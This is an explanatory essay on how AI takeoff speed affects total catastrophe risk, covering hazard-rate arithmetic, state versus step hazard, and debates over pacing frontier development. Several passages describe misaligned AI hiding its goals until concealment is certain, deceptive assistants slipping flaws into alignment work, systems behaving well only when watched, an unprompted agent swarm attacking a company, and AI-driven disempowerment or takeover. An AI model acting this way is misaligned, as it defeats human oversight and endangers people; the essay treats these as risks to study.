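# Weighing total catastrophe risk across AI takeoff speeds

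## What a verdict on takeoff speed has to add up

An AI takeoff is the period when artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Researchers have argued for years about which speed to expect. In 2026, with proposals for governments to slow frontier AI development, they also argue about which speed to aim for. A slow takeoff gives people longer to learn how to keep AI systems under control, but it also means living longer with systems that nobody fully controls, and it may let more companies and states build them. Whether slower is safer overall depends on how large these effects are, and adding them up requires measuring them in a common unit.

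### Measuring a takeoff

Writers have defined "slow" and "fast" takeoff differently, and AI Impacts, a research group, compares two of the definitions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by how long the takeoff lasts. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without that earlier four-year doubling.

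Economic growth is an awkward measure of takeoff speed because output can lag far behind capability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an AI sector that improves gradually while it remains a small part of the economy. Total output would barely move until that sector was close to transforming everything, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's view, expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone, with no economic boom beforehand.

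Measuring the calendar time between two milestones avoids the problem. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy did this in a 2023 model. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. More recent models mostly use two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which are defined in its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The first, the Automated Coder, is AI that automates software engineering so fully that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff period is the number of months between them, and a slow takeoff is one in which this period is long.

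The AI Futures Project uses 18 months as an example of that period at full speed, meaning that developers keep their usual split of compute and nobody restrains them. Three years would then count as slow, although both would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Nobody has yet observed a takeoff, and the group's own median dates for the Automated Coder run from 2027 to 2030, so every figure for what comes after is a judgement. The starting point is also slightly unclear, because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as a model that automates machine learning engineering, which is a wider job than writing software.

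### What a longer takeoff changes

Stretching out the takeoff period changes at least six things:

- Safety researchers get more months to work before the strongest systems exist.
- They can practise on weaker systems, whose failures people can survive, before they face stronger ones.
- The world spends longer exposed to systems capable of great harm.
- More developers may reach the frontier, and each is a further source of danger.
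- Institutions with a long response lag (the time from the first sign of a danger to an effective countermeasure) have a better chance of acting in time.
- Risks from other sources, such as engineered pathogens, run for longer before advanced AI could help to reduce them.

Research time, practice and response lag count in favour of a slow takeoff, while exposure, extra developers and outside risks count against it. On response lag, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the concern that rapid change would leave no room for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. On outside risks, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers the rule of thumb that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the sum of all the others, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is small, because a superintelligence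 could reduce most of the others. That rule concerns the date of superintelligence, not the length of the takeoff, but a longer takeoff from the same starting point also pushes the date back.

Nobody can sum these effects as they stand. Months of research, a count of companies and the chance of a pandemic share no unit.

### The arithmetic of hazard

The usual way to add up these risks is to express them all through the hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, applies this idea to AI, with an irreversible loss of human control as the catastrophe. Successful safety research lowers the hazard rate, another dangerous developer raises it, and a longer takeoff gives it more months to accumulate. Adding up the rate over time gives the cumulative hazard,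 H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H).

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is less than 12 percent because each month's hazard is the chance of catastrophe "given that it has not happened yet". The sixth month's 1 percent applies only to worlds that got through the first five, so slightly less than 1 percent of the original worlds meet catastrophe that month. The difference is trivial over a year but large over ten. The monthly chances then add up to 120 percent, which is impossible for a probability. H is 1.2, and the probability is about 70 percent.

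So we can add hazards but not probabilities, and an exponential relates the two. If we divide the period into very short slices, the chance of surviving a slice of length dt at hazard rate λ is 1 − λ dt, or approximately e^(−λ dt). The world must survive every slice to survive the whole period, so we multiply these chances, which means adding their exponents. The chance of surviving the period is therefore e^(−H), where H is the sum of λ dt over all the slices.

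A probability of catastrophe can also be converted back into H. In its worked example, the AI Futures Project assigns a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to a full-speed takeoff. That leaves a 25 percent chance of survival, so H is ln 4, or 1.386. Two successive periods with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe each give the same H, because each contributes 0.693. Their combined probability of catastrophe is therefore 75 percent, not 100.

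If a policy adds a year of exposure at 1 percent a month, it raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 11 percent in an otherwise safe world, but from 75 to only about 78 percent in a world already facing 75 percent. The extra danger is the same in both cases, an H of 0.12, but in the second world most of it falls on futures where catastrophe would have happened anyway. Comparisons of policies by percentage points therefore depend on the background risk, which is a good reason to compare changes in H first and convert to probabilities at the end.

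Hazards add across sources as well as across months. If three developers each add 1 percent a month to the hazard, the total is 3 percent a month, which gives an H of 0.36 over a year and a probability of catastrophe of about 30 percent. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. In Gan's scenario, whose inputs are estimates based on judgment, it rises to 1.2 a month at the end of a full-speed takeoff. A full month at that rate would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

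These calculations treat the hazard as known, but it isn't. If alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is equally likely to be easy, with an H of zero, or hard, with an H of 2.77, the average H is again about 1.386. But the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent, not the 75 percent that the average H would give, because there is a 50 percent chance of no danger. The correct method is to calculate the probability in each case and then average the results. Using a single H to represent all of a forecaster's uncertainty can mislead, especially when the forecaster is undecided between two very different views of the problem.

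### State hazard and step hazard

Takeoff speed affects different kinds of danger differently. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state hazard, which builds up with each month that a system of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

A patient with a weakened artery faces both a state risk and a step risk. The state risk is that the artery may burst in any month, so waiting a year is about twice as dangerous as waiting six months. The step risk comes from the operation to repair the artery. The patient takes that risk once, and it doesn't depend on when the operation happens if nothing else has changed.

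The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid impact as the standard example of a state risk. The chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use a frontier virology lab as an example of step risk, since the danger lies in developing something new. AI poses both kinds of risk. A deployed model may act against its developers' intentions, and Gan counts this as a state risk because the model has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk.

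The effect of takeoff speed on total risk depends a good deal on how much of the danger is state hazard and how much is step hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems pose a state hazard of 0.02 a month throughout the takeoff and that the climb carries a total step hazard of 0.30. An 18-month takeoff then gives an H of 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66, a probability of 48 percent. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months doubles only the state hazard, so H becomes 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, a probability of 64 percent. To bring the risk back down to the 18-month level, people would have to use the longer takeoff to remove about 35 percent of the 1.02. If all the danger were step hazard, the extra months would add no hazard, and any learning would make the slower takeoff safer.

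Gan derives the general result that, when safety knowledge is left out, a slower path adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. On this accounting, slowing down by itself never lowers H, so the case for a slow takeoff has to rest on what people do with the extra time. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a human-made step risk, while Gan's scenario assumes that the full-speed hazard is split evenly between state and step.

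The result can fail if the risk of a step depends on how fast it is taken. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let step hazard per month rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, as in Gan's model, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months, so speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard over half as many months, so the total doubles, and slower progress is safer even if nobody learns anything along the way. ζ would be above 1 if risky experiments were more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. That seems plausible for AI labs in a hurry, which may skip checks between one model and the next, but nobody knows the value of ζ for AI development.

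Stopping altogether does not remove the state part either. A pause on new models ends the steps while it lasts, but the models already in use still pose whatever danger they did before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point against earlier economic work that treats standing still as perfectly safe. If a risky technology poses a constant hazard for ever, H grows without limit and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. A takeoff lasts only months or years, so the chance of survival need not fall to zero, but it still falls the longer the hazard continues.

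### A slow world and a slowed world

"Is a slow takeoff safer?" can mean either whether worlds where takeoff happens to be slow are safer than worlds where it happens to be fast, or whether slowing takeoff in a given world would make that world safer. An answer to the first question may be only weak evidence about the second. For example, drivers on narrow village lanes go slowly and tend to survive, but a driver who slowed to the same speed on a motorway might not be safer.

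A takeoff can be slow even if nobody decides to slow it down. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), members of the AI Futures Project revise their forecasts and find very fast takeoffs less likely after adding to their forecasting model that developers have to retrain AI models before new algorithms help. One of them also gives a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown serial bottlenecks, which are research stages that must follow one another however much AI labour is available. These are forecasts about which kind of world this is, and they assume that nobody holds development back from going as fast as is technically feasible.

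Evidence that takeoff is naturally slow would suggest not only that people have more months to prepare, but also that AI speeds up AI research less than some fear, and perhaps that it speeds up safety research less too. Rules that slow a fast takeoff would provide the extra months without changing how much AI can speed up either kind of research.

A rule also differs from a technical bottleneck in that it slows only the developers who obey it. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up. Chips can also keep accumulating while a regulator holds developers back, and the AI Futures Project warns that this unused compute could feed a very fast takeoff if an international agreement broke down. However, pacing (deliberately lengthening the takeoff period) lets a regulator choose when the extra months come and require developers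 to use them for safety research, which a natural bottleneck does not.

A slow takeoff can bring danger earlier or later, depending on the comparison. If a slow and a fast world reach the same end point in the same year, the slow one has had powerful AI for longer because its progress was spread over the preceding years, so danger arrives earlier. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with two curves, with the "slow" one higher at every moment until they meet. But if a given world is slowed from the Automated Coder onwards, the takeoff starts at the same time and everything after that happens later.

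People easily switch between the two questions. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project describes worlds with a fast takeoff as more risky, which is a claim about kinds of world. It also estimates how far regulation could cut the risk within a given world. Both claims may well be right, but each needs its own evidence.

Most of the 2026 models study takeoffs that are deliberately slowed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) share one takeoff model. Each starts from a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and models pacing as a pause or a cut in the share of compute that goes to capability research. Gan repeats the main results of *Risk Ceilings* with a 36-month takeoff at full speed, and all but one of the comparisons keep their direction. This tests whether the conclusions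 about pacing hold when the full-speed takeoff is slower, but leaves open whether that slower takeoff is itself safer.

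## The view that a slower takeoff lowers total risk

Slowing down adds state hazard, so people who favour a slow takeoff must believe the extra time removes more hazard than it adds. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, speaking for the plan in Axios' *First look* (2026), wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

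### More research before the dangerous level

Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that "safety progress takes time." Developers build a series of increasingly capable systems, and at each stage they need to learn enough to keep the next system under control. If that takes eight months and the stage lasts three, they will build the next system without knowing how to control it. A slower takeoff gives them more time at each stage.

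In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained why he expects the work to be slow. He thinks developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different architecture. Safety methods may also use compute, which would lengthen training. And a misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its misalignment, so developers can't rely on errors showing up quickly. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough, and that human researchers without AI help would probably need more than a decade.

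A slower takeoff lowers total risk only if safety research removes hazard faster than the added months of exposure build it up. Without protection, the strongest system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as hazardous as a proposed safety limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety, and developers moving at full speed devote only 5 percent. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If research were half as productive, the same protection would take about 34 months.

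Carlsmith sets a much lower bar for delay. He compares how much the risk of losing control falls each year with what people lose by waiting for safe superintelligence. He estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent. On those figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks is easy to achieve for at least a few years. The calculation assumes ideal coordination and leaves out the state hazard, or ongoing risk, from AI systems already in use. If those systems added 1 percent a month, a year of delay would also have to reduce cumulative hazard (H) by 0.12 to break even.

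Holders of this view also disagree about how much time is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the research. One of Amodei's proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates, with wide uncertainty, that this would delay top-expert-dominating AI by only about 3.5 to 5 months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to use.

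### Practice on systems close to the dangerous ones

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

On this view, researchers would study a system that can deceive people or attack computers but is too weak to do irreparable harm. They would find out how it fails, try a remedy, and check whether the remedy still works on a slightly stronger system. A slow takeoff gives them more rounds of this before they face a system whose failure would be irreversible.

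The method depends on lessons from weaker systems carrying over to stronger ones. Gan's model assumes that they do, since knowledge gained at one level keeps lowering the hazard at later levels. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this when he discussed Christiano's essay with him in 2021. He argued that an AI able to conceal 95 percent of the meaning of its actions would do nothing wrong because it would expect its operators to catch it, while an AI certain of complete concealment would misbehave. Operators could therefore spend years with the weaker system and learn only that it behaves well.

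Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might avoid this problem because it doesn't have to wait for the model to misbehave. To do so, it would have to reveal goals that a capable system was trying to hide. Amodei wants to use the extra time for interpretability, alignment, testing and what he calls "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

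This mechanism also depends on progress being fairly smooth as well as slow. A takeoff could last three years and still include a week in which capability jumps, and then most of the practice would have been on systems quite unlike the dangerous one.

### Weaker AI as a safety researcher

Developers may not have to solve alignment for superintelligence themselves. They could align a modest AI research assistant, use it to help align a stronger one, and so on up the scale. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives three reasons why this might work:

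- Building an AI that helps with alignment is much easier than solving alignment.
- Checking alignment research is much easier than doing it.
- Alignment research needs only narrow AI, which may be too weak to be dangerous.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, suggest that a slow takeoff could allow perhaps hundreds of times as much work on securing a good outcome as people had done before it. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. Carlsmith points out that even these researchers would need time, so automating the research doesn't remove the case for delay.

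All of this requires assistants that people can trust before anyone has solved alignment in general. A deceptive assistant could hand over work that looks sound but contains a flaw its human readers miss. One commenter on the post doubts that checking will stay easy, arguing that people can evaluate an AI's alignment only while they are at least somewhat smarter than it. People may be able to check the early assistants themselves. To check more capable ones, they would have to rely on assistants they had already checked, and an early mistake could carry over into later checks.

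For this mechanism to work, the AI assistants must also work on safety. The same AI could speed up capability research, which would shorten the time left for safety work as fast as it made that time more productive. The mechanism therefore fits a deliberately slowed takeoff better than a naturally slow one, in which AI may not help much with any research.

### More time for governments and the public

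Regulators usually respond to a problem after it appears, and then need time to draft, approve and enforce a rule. If powerful but survivable systems are in use for several years, a government can see the danger and finish the rule before much stronger systems arrive. Amodei adds that the public should have a say in how people use AI, which also takes time. According to the LessWrong post, ordinary users may also learn to cope with AI's harmful effects over time.

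The warning from a slower takeoff lowers risk only if governments notice it and respond well. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, because of how they handled Covid. He says the FDA kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries that had most of their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

The record from 2026 is mixed so far. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face unprompted, which helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei notes that by November the White House had set up a line to China for reporting incidents and had backed outside evaluators inside AI companies. These measures may help people learn about dangers sooner, but neither lengthens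 the takeoff.

### Starting soon and going slowly

The LessWrong post combines these mechanisms with an argument about when takeoff should begin. Its two authors tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that the safest combination is short timelines (powerful AI arriving soon) and a slow takeoff. They had no contact with OpenAI and aimed for a version Altman would recognise as his own. They found the case stronger than they had expected, but neither fully accepts it.

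They first argue that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, for much the same reasons as above. They admit that a slow takeoff probably lets more developers reach the frontier, but they think short timelines would partly offset this, because the leaders would still be a few Western companies that might manage to coordinate.

They also accept that a slow takeoff starting late would be better still, since people would get the extra years beforehand too. But they think a late takeoff is less likely to be slow. More companies may have joined the race by then, and they may be less cautious than the current ones. Developers may also have a larger compute overhang, meaning chips, or money for chips, that they could suddenly put to use. A ban on large training runs could create such an overhang.

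Parts of this are outdated. The post describes all the frontier labs as Western, but Gan reports that the AI Futures Project now puts the leading country's lead over its closest rival at only four to eight months. The overhang argument was also uncertain from the start, because if takeoff begins while developers can still buy many more chips, a surge in spending could speed it up partway through.

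The argument's last step is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems and regulators can see what they are regulating. So it can make sense to give up some months before takeoff for extra months during it. A leading developer might reduce risk by using up the overhang early, so that later progress is smoother.

One commenter estimates that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months during takeoff, because developers would catch up on some of the lost progress. Such a pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research, so the pause would gain six early months and lose the equivalent of 30. Both figures are guesses, and the answer changes if a regulator can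 stop developers from using the accumulated chips. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, if the agreement breaks down, governments would do this by destroying the data centres built since it began.

Even if every step in the argument is correct, the safest path might still be very dangerous. The authors hope that developers would coordinate once tests showed a clear danger, and that AI assistants would then help with alignment. They say this is the part they understand least.

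Another commenter objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. He imagines two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the chance of survival is 1 percent with restraint and zero if companies accelerate. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. The average chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent with restraint, so he prefers acceleration.

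The result depends heavily on the assumption that restraint achieves little in the first world. If restraint gave a 45 percent chance of survival there, the two policies would tie. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is hard, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent if governments carry out his group's decade-long plan. Someone who shares his estimate would reach the opposite conclusion from the commenter's.

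### Whether anyone uses the time

One objection is that extra months help only if people use them for safety. A company could spend a pause selling its existing models, as in an option Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, where all compute goes to customers and none to capability or safety research. Gan also considers a pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety, raising safety's share from 5 to 55 percent. Both pauses delay the next model, but only the second greatly increases safety research. Carlsmith would rather require developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage, which gives them a reason to do the safety work.

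Supporters of slow takeoff can reply that people learn from AI systems even without setting aside time for it. Users find faults that laboratory tests miss, and outside researchers study models already on sale. Developers learned something from the Hugging Face attack about how large groups of agents behave, although nobody had planned it as an alignment experiment. The LessWrong post even suggests that releasing a powerful system can be safer than holding it back, if developers are confident enough in it, because release produces this kind of evidence.

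This reply is correct but incomplete, because people learn this way only by living with the systems, and state hazard builds up while they do. People learned from the Hugging Face attack, but it was also a failure of control, and Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar motives could have done catastrophic damage. Ordinary use is also least likely to expose the failures Kokotajlo worries about most, since a system that hides its aims would behave well with customers too.

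## The view that a slower takeoff raises total risk

The case against a slow takeoff uses the same arithmetic as the case for it, but puts more weight on the hazard that extra months add. A longer takeoff could add hazard in at least five ways: dangerous systems could stay in use for longer, more developers could reach the frontier, people could take many small steps without fully checking each one, developers could become too rich to regulate easily, and accidents could get worse while people fail to coordinate a response.

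Some of these effects multiply. If a takeoff lasts twice as long and involves twice as many developers throughout, the state hazard is four times as large. Safety research would then have to cut each developer's monthly hazard by three quarters to keep the state hazard from rising.

### Who holds this view

Few people claim that a slow takeoff is worse than a fast one overall. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, reports that some speakers, though only a handful, cite gradual development as a reason to expect less danger. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises several worries about slow takeoff but concludes that it is safer on the whole. A few commenters on LessWrong prefer a fast takeoff, or think it better in some respects, partly because it would probably leave a single AI in control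 instead of many competing ones.

JP Addison comes fairly close to this view in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), a discussion post on the EA Forum. After years of expecting a fast takeoff with one winner, Addison had become "at least half-persuaded" that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, meaning that several AI systems or developers would hold comparable power. Addison was "much more worried about race-to-the-bottom dynamics" in that world, in which competitors cut back on safety to keep up with each other. But Addison accepted that alignment gets easier if people have more than one attempt at it, and did not say which effect was larger.

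A more common claim is that a slow takeoff would still be very dangerous. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares this process to a slow takeoff in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

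*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a scenario in which early AI systems are fairly kind and defences against dangerous ones work, but nobody fully solves alignment. Many AI systems then compete for the resources of the solar system, and the ones keenest to seize them come to dominate. The author guesses that most biological humans would die out 10 to 80 years later, but is very uncertain.

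Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor that post estimates whether a fast takeoff would be safer, so their arguments are reasons to worry about a slow takeoff but not to speed it up. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* also points out that many people use "slow" to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a jumpy one. Warnings about smooth takeoffs are therefore not always about long ones.

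### More months with dangerous systems in use

State hazard builds up for as long as dangerous systems stay in use. The number of months may understate the exposure, because a model is likely to be used by more companies, and to have access to more accounts and equipment, after two years on the market than after two months. In the takeoff model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a developer that slows down or pauses also has more compute when it reaches each later capability level, and it could use that compute to run more copies of the same AI model.

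People who favour a slow takeoff can accept all this and still dispute the numbers. If a takeoff takes twice as long, the average monthly state hazard has to halve for the total to stay the same. A remedy that researchers find early helps lower that average because it reduces the hazard in every later month.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Addison, doubted that the remedies will arrive in time because people can watch software misbehave and still not know how to fix it. He thought a takeoff of a hundred years would be slow enough. Ten years might be enough if alignment had a simple, cheap solution that was found immediately, but even then it could take years or decades for everyone to agree to use it. By that standard, stretching a takeoff from 18 months to 36 might add a good deal of exposure without leaving enough time for a solution. Byrnes wanted people to start alignment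 research well in advance, and did not conclude that takeoff should be fast.

Another reply is that a slower takeoff adds less risk than the argument claims. The argument tends to assume that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because the strongest AI turns out to be aligned and can protect people from the rest. If the strongest systems remain dangerous, a fast takeoff only means that people start living with them sooner. Until the slower takeoff ends, the slowed world would have weaker systems on any given date than the fast one. The extra months with those weaker systems could still be bad, but they would partly replace months with stronger ones.

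### More developers at the frontier

A lead that is decisive in a short takeoff may matter much less in a long one. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading developer. If takeoff takes three months, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes each of them three years, they are in takeoff together for 30 months.

In their essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord expect a slow takeoff to be more multipolar because a company that builds advanced AI commercially would probably license copies of it, and because its competitors would have time to produce alternatives. In the discussion with Addison, a participant posting as Mauricio added that AI would look useful earlier in its development, so more companies would have a reason to join the race.

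Each extra developer adds its own hazard and makes safety harder for the others. In a fast takeoff, an aligned AI might only have to be capable enough to stop people from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, misaligned systems may already be in use, and the aligned AI would have to compete with them while staying safe. It could lose to them if the measures that keep it safe also make it less capable.

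Byrnes used the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, money and compute developers need to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one that does the same job. In a fast takeoff with one winner, only the winner has to spend these extra resources, whereas every developer has to in a slow, multipolar takeoff. Byrnes thought all developers might accept 1 percent more training time but were much less likely to accept a hundred times the compute plus three years of testing.

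Some supporters of slow takeoff accept that the effect exists but dispute its size. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, for example, treats short timelines as a partial remedy. Mauricio questioned the effect itself, because a slow takeoff might give one developer enough time and economies of scale to build a large lead. This seems less likely between countries, since the leading country is only narrowly ahead, but one company could still pull away from its domestic rivals.

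Cotton-Barratt and Ord replied differently, arguing that having several developers also has advantages. It would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now and make people less exposed to a hidden fault or sudden betrayal by any one system. They did not think multipolar outcomes were clearly good overall. More developers could raise the risk of an accident or a race while lowering the risk that a single AI seizes control, and simply counting developers would miss the second effect.

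### Small steps without a full check

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first nuclear test and to the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Physicists considered beforehand whether the nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and scientists later examined fears about the collider. In both cases there was one obvious moment to stop and check. In a slow takeoff, each model is only a little stronger than the last, so developers may never reach a step that seems big enough to justify a full review.

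Dividing a takeoff into small steps doesn't by itself make it safe, because small risks can add up to a large one. In an invented example, if developers take ten steps and each has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined probability is about 26 percent. A single leap with a 20 percent chance would be safer.

Repeated success can also make people careless. Developers might compare each new model with the previous one, find little difference, and release it. After ten releases, the current model could be very different from the last one anyone tested thoroughly. A customer who had used all ten without trouble would probably regard an eleventh as routine.

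The essay replies that engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a danger before it becomes a catastrophe, because they can reason more easily about a system that resembles one they already know. They may still skip checks, but this suggests that each check they do make is more informative, which may or may not make up for the ones they miss.

The effect also depends on why takeoff is slow. Developers in a naturally slow takeoff could skip checks for years, whereas a safety standard of the kind Carlsmith proposes would require a check before each new stage. A regulator would still have to decide where each stage ends, which is hard when capability rises smoothly.

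### Developers too rich to regulate

A slow takeoff gives companies years to make money from AI that is powerful but not yet superhuman. Addison worried that these companies would be much harder to influence by the critical time. Addison thought that if a safe system cost 10 percent more to build than an unsafe one, people could probably persuade a few small labs to pay the difference, as long as the labs were not yet "ruthlessly optimized". Making a trillion-dollar company give up 10 percent of its budget would take a great deal of public pressure.

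Mauricio did not see why growth would make companies ignore safety. In the worst case, a slow takeoff would leave companies under almost no pressure from customers and regulators, but so would a sufficiently fast one, so companies would be equally hard to influence. Mauricio considered that a slow takeoff could be worse if companies hid accidents from their own staff or avoided hiring people who care about safety. But companies also want talented employees who understand the systems they work on, and trying to hide a risk can backfire by drawing attention to it.

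Mauricio then restated Addison's argument and found a step missing. Why would the head of a small lab be more willing to sacrifice profit for safety than the head of a large one? Mauricio suggested two possible answers:

- Shareholders see how valuable AI has become and appoint executives who care only about profit.
- Competition becomes more intense, and only the companies with such executives survive.

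Mauricio doubted both. Shareholders who have already grown rich might care less about a little more money, and clearer evidence of danger might make them more willing to pay for safety. One company might also get far enough ahead to avoid the worst of the competition. Addison replied, "This all seems reasonable," but did not choose between the two answers.

Mauricio questions whether the effect exists, and neither participant offered evidence about how executives behave as AI companies grow. Addison's argument has also weakened since 2021, because the leading developers have become large companies before any takeoff from the Automated Coder has begun. They would be large even in a very fast takeoff starting now. A slower one could still make them richer, but most of the opportunity to influence them while they were small has gone.

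Companies could also gain power over the governments meant to regulate them. Addison suggested that private interests might capture governments, or that AI propaganda might make it harder for governments to function. *No Fast Takeoff* argues that the risks of a slow takeoff may be greater than people often think, because a corporation built around AI would depend less on its workers and customers and could move its profits anywhere. Such corporations would make capital more valuable relative to labour. People in countries without a share of that capital might get little help, since non-strategic aid across borders has consistently been less than 1 percent of GDP.

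Supporters of slow takeoff can accept that it lets companies grow more powerful but reply that it also gives governments more time. A law passed early could bind developers before they were strong enough to defeat it. Whether the extra time helps depends on whether governments or companies use it faster, and a company already selling AI has a strong reason to start lobbying before legislators have agreed on a draft.

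### Worsening accidents without coordination

Small accidents might warn people in time to prevent a large one, but Byrnes has described a disastrous slow takeoff in which people never coordinate well enough to do so. The accidents get worse over a number of years and end in an irreversible catastrophe.

Each accident may make everyone want more caution without giving any one developer enough reason to stop, since a developer that stops alone loses business while its rivals continue. In the discussion with Addison, Byrnes argued that once powerful code is publicly available, nobody can stop people from using and improving it. He also noted that standards committees, governments and treaty negotiators work slowly.

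Accidents during a slower takeoff could make coordination harder. If AI advisers mislead politicians, or a government's AI surveillance system fails badly, the institutions that have to respond may become weaker and less trusted. Developers may also fix only the visible fault, which could teach the system to behave well only when people are watching. There would then be fewer warnings before a much larger failure.

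Mauricio disputed the pessimism about coordination, arguing that a slow takeoff makes it more likely that small and medium accidents frighten people early enough to change regulations and what they buy. Companies that expect this would have a reason to take some care beforehand. The response to the Hugging Face attack gives each side some support, since the White House backed more oversight but governments did not agree to slow development.

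The accidents might also never happen. Early systems may fail in ways that seem too minor to alarm anyone, while later ones may be capable enough to hide their aims until they can achieve them. People would then get neither the warnings Mauricio hopes for nor the series of disasters Byrnes describes, and might spend the extra years believing they were safer than they were.

Byrnes considers a fast takeoff even worse than his slow scenario. It would leave people with the same coordination problem and less time to solve it. The slow takeoff would be more dangerous only if the accidents damaged people's ability to cooperate more than the warnings and extra years improved it.

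## The view that what matters is when the extra time comes

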